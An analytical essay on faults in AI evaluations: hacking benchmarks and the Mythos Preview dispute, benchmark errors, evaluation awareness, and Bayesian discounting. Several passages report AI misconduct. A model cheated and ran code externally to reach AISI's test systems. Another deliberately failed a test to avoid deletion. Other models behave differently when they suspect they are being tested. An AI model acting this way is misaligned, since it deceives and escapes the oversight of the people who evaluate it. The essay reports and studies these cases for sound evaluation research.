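Cheating could have made GPT-5.6 Sol's score far too high, but a 2024 test of hacking ability, CyberSecEval 2, produced scores that were too low. Meta reported that language models were poor at exploiting software flaws. Two months later, Google researchers gave one of the models Meta had tested ordinary research tools and more attempts, and its score on one part of the test rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

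In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics answered that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. Finding a vulnerability, or weakness in a program, is a separate skill from writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the weakness. Later evidence supports Anthropic on exploits but leaves open how much better Mythos is at finding vulnerabilities.

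### One reply and no tools

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) tested models on randomly generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw. A model passed if it supplied an input that triggered the flaw. Every program came with a hidden solution, so it was solvable, and models could not have memorised the answers because the programs were random. Most models scored zero on buffer overflows, a common flaw in which input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", though they expected scores to rise as models got better at coding.

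The tasks and the grader in CyberSecEval 2 were mostly sound, but the elicitation was very weak. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, pointed out that the model saw the source code once and had to answer without writing out its reasoning, running the program or correcting an answer that was almost right. Their system, Project Naptime, gave models a code browser, Python and a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. It also checked automatically whether an answer worked, so a model could make up to 20 separate attempts and keep the best.

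These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt and better crash detection, one attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with better crash detection for memory corruption) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
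| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Tools accounted for most of the improvement on buffer overflows, raising the score for a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71. Twenty attempts without tools scored only 0.20. Those successes each earned half marks, so even unlimited attempts would probably have levelled off around 0.50.

On memory corruption, a wider class of flaws, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 before the model got any help, because Glazunov and Brand improved the grader with a standard program that detects memory errors more reliably. Starting from 0.32, tools alone added 0.04 and extra attempts alone added 0.10, but the two together added 0.44. Models rarely explored several ideas within one attempt, so they needed fresh attempts to make full use of the tools.

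Glazunov and Brand also noticed that some of Meta's puzzles had a much easier solution than the intended one. Removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55, so the improvement they announced for this category, from 0.24 to 0.76, includes some puzzles solved the easier way. The 0.24 starting point is also too high for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. The widely repeated "20x" improvement applies only to buffer overflows.

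Tools did little for weaker models. With Naptime and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on buffer overflows, compared with 0.19 without the tools. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26, but 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, so Naptime's own low scores were partly due to its prompt.

Counting the best of 20 attempts is fairer in a hacking test than in a bookkeeping test. A hacker can see which input crashed the program and discard the rest, but a client couldn't tell which of 20 ledgers was right, so the same method would inflate a bookkeeper's score.

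Meta's scores were roughly reproducible, so its mistake was to treat one quick reply as the limit of what the models could do. But Glazunov and Brand agreed with its practical conclusion about 2024, that models needed substantial progress before they could matter to the daily work of security researchers, who must search large programs without knowing whether they contain a flaw. That progress began quickly. By November 2024, Google's successor to Naptime had found an unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, as Willison (2024) noted. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models in the June tests.

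### Scores that rise with the budget

By 2026, testers routinely gave models tools, and the computing budget had become the more important limit. In March, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the security company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve about another 8% of the tasks.

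Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at 5.4 points each. Further gains get expensive at that rate, but a run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60.

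*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) extended the work to software engineering, mathematics and medicine, testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large compute budgets, so a low cap can hide more of a new model's ability than an old one's. The effect varied by subject. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

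Some of these gains depended on help that a real user may not have. In half of the runs outside cybersecurity, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and could try again, much as GPT-4 did in the MIT procedure. This is reasonable for hacking, where an attack visibly works or fails. The feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, but a user with a hard question would have nobody to provide it.

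The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, AISI estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first.

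The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set in May was one that took experts 12 hours, and success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the longest task.

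A low score is a lower bound on a model's ability. If the grader is sound and the model didn't cheat or remember the answer, one success proves that the model can do the task with the effort the testers allowed, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with that effort. A score of 5% therefore means that the model can solve at least 5% of the tasks with the tools, attempts and tokens it was given.

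Testers can learn more by raising the budget until the score stops improving, but the plateau applies only to the set-up they tested. In the corrected memory-corruption test, GPT-4 Turbo without Naptime's tools scored 0.32 with both ten and 20 attempts, but it scored 0.55 with the tools.

When a test informs a safety decision, its budget should be at least what a plausible attacker would spend. An attacker who wants one valuable exploit can afford to repeat a $60 run many times.

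### Anthropic's evidence for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

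| Anthropic's test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes in the two mildest categories, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | Roughly 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program, from the same starting points | 0 | 10 |

The most striking result is on Firefox, where successes rose from two in several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 to 181, an increase far too large to be chance. But the model was attacking known flaws in one part of the browser, so the result measures its ability to exploit flaws rather than find them.

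The open-source test can be used to compare how well the models find vulnerabilities, because each model made one run from each starting point. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, a much smaller gain than for exploits. The comparison is rough, because one model may have used more computing power per run.

Carlini and colleagues also reported thousands of new, serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A new flaw can't have been in the training data, so contamination is not a concern. Outsiders could check very few of these findings because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and Anthropic kept the details private. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some reports, which will let others confirm later that it had those reports in April.

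Contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. Anthropic sends its most severe findings for human review first, so those 198 may not be typical of the thousands that remain.

### Small models pointed at the right code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, gave small, cheap models the vulnerable code from two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. All eight models found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the flaw in OpenBSD, and another came close. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model itself, and that much of the ability to find flaws was already widely available.

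Fort had isolated the relevant function for the models and explained its context. He acknowledged that this did not test whether they could find a flaw in a large program on their own or build a working exploit. Some of the coverage claimed far more than he did. The Decoder's headline was *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although the article noted that Mythos might still be better at building exploits.

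A reader then asked whether the small models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw had been repaired. Fort ran each of six models three times on the flawed code and three times on the repaired code. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18, so they were only 1.5 times as likely to flag the code when the flaw was present.

False alarms that frequent would make a broad search almost useless without further checks. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. It would raise about 667 alarms for each real flaw it found. Fort answers that a good system filters the alarms, but in that case the test of isolated functions is weak evidence of how well the whole search would work.

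Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw, with no hint about where to look. In 80 attempts, no model fully identified either flaw, and only three attempts named the right function as the main problem. Results were much better when Semgrep supplied just the function, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then explained much of the FreeBSD flaw every time.

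Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts, but found it in all three runs by a third security company, Vidoc Security. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc told models which file to examine, had them divide it into sections, and sent a separate agent to inspect each one. GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time but only partly reproduced two other discoveries.

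As with Naptime, a better procedure revealed an ability in Opus 4.6 that hadn't appeared with a simple prompt, so Semgrep's failures don't show that older models couldn't find these flaws. Vidoc's successes are also limited evidence, because the company chose files it knew contained flaws and didn't report how many false alarms the other sections produced.

The costs are also inconclusive. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, so searching 1,000 files might cost up to $30,000. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on the thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other problems. Older models might have found some of the same flaws at a similar price, but nobody had shown that they could do so without being told which files mattered. None of the three companies included Mythos Preview in these tests, so they could not measure its advantage.

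### Epoch AI's review

On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* brought together the public evidence. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

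The index mixes tests with different conditions. Some count a single attempt, while others count the best of eight, 12 or 16, and Epoch had to estimate how many tasks in some benchmarks were solvable. The wide interval is therefore more informative than the seven-month figure alone. A direct comparison still supports the same conclusion. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security practitioner. Mythos was also much more expensive to run.

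Sceptics had good reason to think Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were closer, because they were often looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, covered that version. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before. GPT-5.5 later matched that figure. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, on industrial equipment, in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could easily be chance. Many older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they could not have shown a large gap.

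The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch found that newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching. Searching harder with the same model may well turn up more flaws, so the rise alone can't show how much the new model contributed.

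Individual projects reported very different results. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch judged that previous models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. That could matter a great deal, because people have to check every report.

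### Evidence since the review

Fort reported in a comment on the practitioner's essay that AISLE had found six more confirmed vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan. This undermines a possible defence of the curl result, that earlier tools had left almost nothing to find. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* describes three more that AISLE found in FreeBSD after Anthropic's search there. These findings show that Mythos missed real flaws and that a well-designed system can compete with it. The effort behind the searches may have differed, though, so the results don't establish which model is better at a fixed budget.

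Semgrep later reported in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* that Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. The test covered only one type of flaw, in which a program lets users reach someone else's data. Semgrep also graded Mythos by a different method from the others and ran it in a product that looks for many types of flaw at once. The result is a reason to doubt that Mythos leads on every kind of search, but it is weak evidence about Mythos's general ability.

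The case for a jump in exploitation ability is now slightly stronger. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, completed 36.7% of Irregular's multi-step attack scenarios, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. AISI's July work is a reason to be cautious about all such comparisons, because the gap between two models can grow or shrink with the token budget.

None of these scores measures the danger to a well-defended organisation. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, the founder of Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said the public reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effect in the field.

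Doubts about vulnerability discovery also matter less to Anthropic's decision than many sceptics assumed. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. This ability is the best-supported part of the claim, and the small-model tests did not measure it.

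## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview became narrower as outsiders examined it, but much of it survived. Most of the other disputed findings also survived in part.

| Finding | Direction | Main fault | Size of the correction | Who found it, and how soon | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is in the top 10% on the bar exam | Bullish | Unsuitable comparison group | 90th percentile to 62nd or 68th | Martínez, two months | GPT-4 passed |
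| GPT-4 answers every MIT question | Bullish | Leaked solutions, retries guided by the answer key, lenient marking | 100% to roughly 60% | Three students, two days | A strong score for 2023 |
| Sakana's kernels run 10 to 100 times faster | Bullish | Exploited grader | Down to 10% to 100% faster (preliminary) | Users of X, days | Some genuine speedups |
| Reasoning models collapse on larger puzzles | Sceptical | Impossible puzzles, all-or-nothing scoring, over-broad claim | Few scores changed, but the "fundamental" barrier did not hold up | Outside readers, days | Long answers without tools are unreliable |
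| AI slows programmers by 19% | Sceptical | Over-broad headlines | None to the figure itself | METR, which warned readers at publication | The result for 16 developers |
| SWE-bench Verified scores | Both | Unfair tests, remembered fixes | At least 16% of tasks flawed | OpenAI, which helped build it, 18 months | Real progress, of uncertain size |
| SWE-Bench Pro scores | Both | Broken tasks, fixes available online | About 30% of tasks broken | Datacurve, eight months; OpenAI, ten | 642 checked tasks |
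| o3 solves 25% of FrontierMath | Bullish | Probably a costlier set-up than the public version | 25% to 10% | Epoch AI, four months | Possibly accurate for that set-up |
| Low scores on FrontierMath | Sceptical | Errors in problems and answer keys | GPT-5.5 from 35% to 73% on Tier 4 | Epoch AI, about 18 months | The order of the models |
| GPT-5 solves ten Erdős problems | Bullish | Old solutions presented as new | Ten to none | Bloom, days | A useful literature search |
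| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Bullish | Cheating | Anywhere from 11 to over 270 hours | METR, before publication | The long-run trend |
| Language models are poor at exploiting flaws | Sceptical | Weak elicitation | 0.05 to 1.00 on one part of the test | Google, two months | Models of 2024 were of little use to professionals |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking ability | Bullish | Claims wider than the evidence | Narrowed mainly to exploits | Epoch AI, two months | About seven months ahead of the trend |

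### How each fault moves a score

Weak elicitation, broken tasks, wrong answer keys and all-or-nothing scoring all lower scores. Meta's hacking test gave GPT-4 Turbo no tools, Apple's larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and FrontierMath's grader rejected correct answers. All-or-nothing scoring differs slightly because the score can be accurate even though it doesn't show how close a model came.

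Contamination, exploited graders and lax tests push scores up. Models remembered published fixes to SWE-bench problems, Sakana's system bypassed the output check, and some SWE-Bench Pro tests passed code that did only part of the job.

A badly chosen comparison group can make AI look better or worse than it is. GPT-4's bar exam percentile fell from about the 90th to below the 50th when Martínez compared it only with people who had passed. Biased selection can also distort results in either direction. In METR's second trial, developers held back the tasks on which AI helped most, which hid a speedup, while a company that announces only its successes creates the opposite bias. Headlines can exaggerate a sound result about AI's limits as easily as one about its abilities.

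One fault in an evaluation can also lead to another. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. Broken tasks normally lower scores, but this one may have encouraged cheating, which raises them.

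When a grader makes errors in both directions, the net effect depends on how good the model is. Let q be the share of tasks the model really solves, a the chance that the grader rejects correct work, and b the chance that it accepts faulty work. The reported score is then

s = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b = b + q(1 − a − b)

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 5% of faulty work. A model that solves 20% of the tasks will score 22%, which is 2 points too high, while a model that solves 90% will score 81.5%, which is 8.5 points too low. The errors cancel only for a model that solves a third of the tasks.

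### Levels, rankings and trends

The formula also shows why some corrections raised every score but barely changed the order of the models. If a and b are the same for all models and add up to less than one, a better model still scores higher, but the gaps between models shrink. In the example, a real gap of 70 points is measured as 59.5. The errors in FrontierMath and MMLU roughly fit this pattern. A uniform error in METR's estimates of human working time would likewise leave the doubling time unchanged.

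Rankings change when a fault affects some models more than others. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rose to second place after a revision. One grading program they examined accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so a model could lose points because of how it writes numbers. That may explain much of R1's low rank, because when most models get nearly everything right, losing a few points is enough to fall behind almost all of them.

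Cheating also varies between models. AISI found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not consistently do so more or less often. Testers therefore can't correct for cheating by subtracting the same amount from every score. They can't rely on the models' own accounts either, because when asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

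Better tools and larger budgets often help stronger models most, as Project Naptime and AISI's hacking tests showed. Elicitation can therefore change the trend across models as well as the level of their scores.

### Who found the faults

Outsiders made the fastest corrections, each in only days, using material that anyone could get. The MIT students had the paper's dataset, users of X could run Sakana's kernels, and Bloom maintained the list of Erdős problems.

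FrontierMath's errors took about 18 months to come to light, probably in part because its problems are private. Secrecy protects them from contamination, but it also prevents most mathematicians from noticing a wrong answer. SWE-bench's tests and fixes were public, so anyone could inspect the tests, but any developer could also train a model on the fixes.

Several critics had a commercial interest in the result. Google's researchers corrected Meta, OpenAI criticised a benchmark on which a competitor had just overtaken it, and companies that sell security tools questioned Anthropic's claims. Some of these criticisms held up. Scale AI's staff, for example, confirmed many of the reported faults in their own benchmark. AISLE's small-model test was less convincing, because most of the models' verdicts on the repaired code were false alarms.

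Organisations also corrected themselves. METR published its doubts about its second trial and its time horizons, and Epoch re-examined its own benchmark questions. Without these disclosures, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the selection effects in METR's trial or the wrong answer keys in a private benchmark.

### Sceptical and bullish findings

Most of the bullish findings failed because the number was wrong or counted something other than what was claimed. GPT-4 had not really answered every MIT question, and the ten Erdős problems already had solutions. The sceptical findings more often had roughly the right number for the conditions tested, but people mistook those results for the limits of AI. Meta's scores were reproducible, most of Apple's measurements held up, and METR's 19% still stands. FrontierMath is an exception, because many of its scores were too low.

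This difference makes sense because a low score sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. To set an upper bound, researchers also need tasks hard enough to reach it, and they may not have them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set the bound from those tasks alone.

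Newer models make sceptical findings out of date, even the sound ones. The same progress can make a faulty optimistic claim look right in hindsight. GPT-5 later matched o3's disputed score, and an AI model solved an open Erdős problem soon after Bloom's correction, but neither success makes the original evidence sound. Judging studies only by whether their claims later came true would reward careless optimistic work because models kept improving.

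### Models that suspect a test

A low score may mean that a model can't do a task, that the testers failed to bring out its ability, or that the model deliberately did worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

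A model that fails tests but works normally elsewhere has to tell the two situations apart. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 also reported this figure. An alignment evaluation tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

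The 96% figure doesn't show that the model believed it was in a test or that it changed its behaviour. The figure also covers only tests. If the model had the same suspicion in 96% of its real work, the suspicion would be useless for telling tests from real work.

Another measure gives a lower figure for the same model, Mythos 5.2. In a review discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal activity and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

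A model's statements are a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test. IAPS cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests or only mentioned them less often.

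Models differ in how much their behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the added line, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less, but peralice's result suggests that some of this improvement might be confined to tests that the models recognise.

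*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better there. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its behavior more than whether it notices that it is being tested.

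Most of this evidence concerns behaviour, so it reveals little about how often models hide abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but acknowledges that they might have stronger ones than the company believes. This doubt is hard to remove with ordinary testing methods. When testers suspect weak elicitation, they can add tools and raise the budget until the score levels off. But the score may also level off if a model is deliberately holding back, and the plateau will look like the limit of its ability.

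### How common the faults are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The review started with 46,114 papers, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model to 522, and a team of 29 experts to the final 445. The experts then recorded how each paper chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

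| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

About five in six papers compared results without estimating how much could be due to chance. Nearly half of the definitions given were for abilities whose meaning experts dispute.

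These figures count missing precautions, not proven errors. A paper may rank the models correctly without reporting error margins, and even careful work may rely on a wrong answer key. The counts are also approximate, because the experts had to use judgement. Two experts reviewed each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

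Truong and colleagues, at Stanford, looked for faulty questions directly. They started from a record of which models had answered which questions correctly. If a model's total score is a good summary of its ability, its chance of answering a question correctly follows this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The formula implies that models that get one question right tend to get the others right too. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak ones answer correctly, the question, its answer key or the grader may be faulty.

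Researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models for each, and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in every benchmark. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. The benchmarks have between 252 and 5,693 questions each, so 42 faulty questions would be 17% of the smallest and less than 1% of the largest.

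The method can't flag a question that every model gets wrong, because there is no difference between models to analyse. It may also flag a good question that tests an unusual skill. Truong and colleagues recommend using at least 60 models from ten or more organisations, since similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

For GSM8K, their paper gives three different rates of faulty questions. The introduction puts the rate at about 5%. The labels they use to test their method mark 88 of 997 questions (about 9%) as ambiguous or having a wrong answer in the key. They also examined the first 100 questions and found about 30 invalid, but roughly 28 of those were counted because of faults in how one leaderboard's program read the answers. A better grader would fix those cases without any change to the questions.

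Stanford HAI's news article, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), then overgeneralized the lowest of these figures. It reported that the researchers had examined thousands of benchmarks and found as many as one in 20 invalid. They had examined nine benchmarks, and the 5% in the paper refers to questions in GSM8K.

Faulty questions do the most harm on saturated benchmarks, which are common. Tidler and colleagues (2026), in *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, summarise an analysis that classed half of 60 language-model benchmarks as saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the questions private did not reliably prevent saturation.

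### Why famous reversals can't give a rate

The 13 findings in the table can't show how often evaluations fail, because the table includes only findings that someone disputed or corrected. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 evaluations, and critics re-examine the 50 most famous and find 20 faulty. A list of famous reversals will have 20 entries whether ten or 500 of the other 950 evaluations are faulty.

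The list is also a poor guide to which faults are most common, because critics tend to check claims that are surprising, widely quoted and easy to test. Anyone with the right graphics chip can time a kernel, but weak elicitation may stay hidden until someone builds a better set-up. Weak elicitation is therefore probably more common than its share of the list suggests.

The larger number of bullish cases could arise because critics check bullish findings more often, so it doesn't show that evaluations usually overstate what AI can do. If bullish and sceptical findings were equally common and equally likely to be faulty, but critics checked half of the bullish ones and a tenth of the sceptical ones, they would uncover five times as many faulty bullish findings.

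A real estimate would require thoroughly re-testing a random sample of evaluations. Bean and colleagues covered a broad set of papers but did not rerun the benchmarks. Truong and colleagues checked individual questions but picked the most suspicious ones. In its latest reviews, Epoch AI tried to judge each benchmark as a whole but reached a verdict on only half of them.

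## How far a disputed result should move a forecast

Nobody knows how often AI evaluations fail, so forecasters have no standard discount for disputed results. Ignoring such a result would waste evidence, because even a doubtful test is often right. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to turn a rough judgement about a test's quality into a definite change in belief.

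### Discounting for possible faults

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a certain kind of company network on its own. The model then passes a test of that ability. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio. This is how many times more likely the model is to pass if it has the ability than if it doesn't. If models with the ability pass 90% of the time and models without it pass 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.

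Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%.

That calculation assumes a sound test. Let q be the chance that the test is sound, and suppose that on an unsound test the model would pass half the time whether or not it had the ability. The likelihood ratio is then

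(0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)) / (0.1q + 0.5(1 − q))

If q is 0.6, this is 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, and the forecaster's belief rises to 42% instead of 69%.

| Chance that the test is sound | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 69% |
| 90% | 6.1 | 61% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 53% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 42% |
| 40% | 1.9 | 33% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 0% | 1.0 | 20% |

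A weighted average, with a 60% weight on 69% and a 40% weight on 20%, gives almost 50%, which is too high because the pass is also evidence about the test. The forecaster thought the model probably lacked the ability, so a sound test had only a 26% chance of producing a pass, while an unsound one had a 50% chance. The pass therefore lowers the chance that the test was sound from 60% to 44%. Three MIT students were suspicious of GPT-4's perfect score for the same reason.

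*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) analyses a similar model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In that model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and each report changes both the listener's belief in the claim and their trust in the source. Even if a sound test is never wrong and an unsound one gives random results, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 4 when q is 0.6. A better pass mark or a larger set of tasks can't raise the ratio above that, so to get stronger evidence the forecaster has to find out whether the test is sound.

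The limit depends on how easily a faulty test could produce the result. A broken grader can produce a high score much more easily than it can produce an exploit that outsiders run themselves. If an unsound test would give a pass only 1% of the time, the ratio in the original example is about 8.5 even when q is 0.6.

Merdes and colleagues argue that neither this model nor its main rival solves the problem of building up trust in a source from its own reports. A forecaster therefore has to estimate q some other way, such as by inspecting the tasks. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests estimating the reliability of a scientific argument by judging its parts separately and multiplying the results. An AI evaluation has six such parts, which are its tasks, elicitation, grader, score, comparison and headline. If each has a 90% chance of being sound, given that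 those before it are, there is only a 53% chance that all six are sound.

Error rates in other fields are another reason not to start close to 100%. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. Many such errors would not change a paper's conclusion, so the 11% figure does not measure how often conclusions are wrong.

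Soundness also depends on the claim. Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate for its purpose rather than whether it is correct in every detail. SWE-bench Verified was adequate for showing that models had improved greatly since 2023, but not for deciding whether a model that scored 81% was better than one that scored 80%. For the same test, q can be 0.95 for one claim and 0.5 for another. If someone has already measured a fault, as with the wrong answer keys in MMLU, correcting the score is better than discounting it.

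### When the likely fault has a direction

Many faults push a test's results mainly one way, so an unsound test doesn't always behave like a coin toss. The next table keeps the 20% starting point and the 60% chance that the test is sound, but changes how an unsound test behaves.

| What an unsound test would do | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No fault possible (q = 1) | 69% | 3% |
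| Pass or fail the model at random | 42% | 8% |
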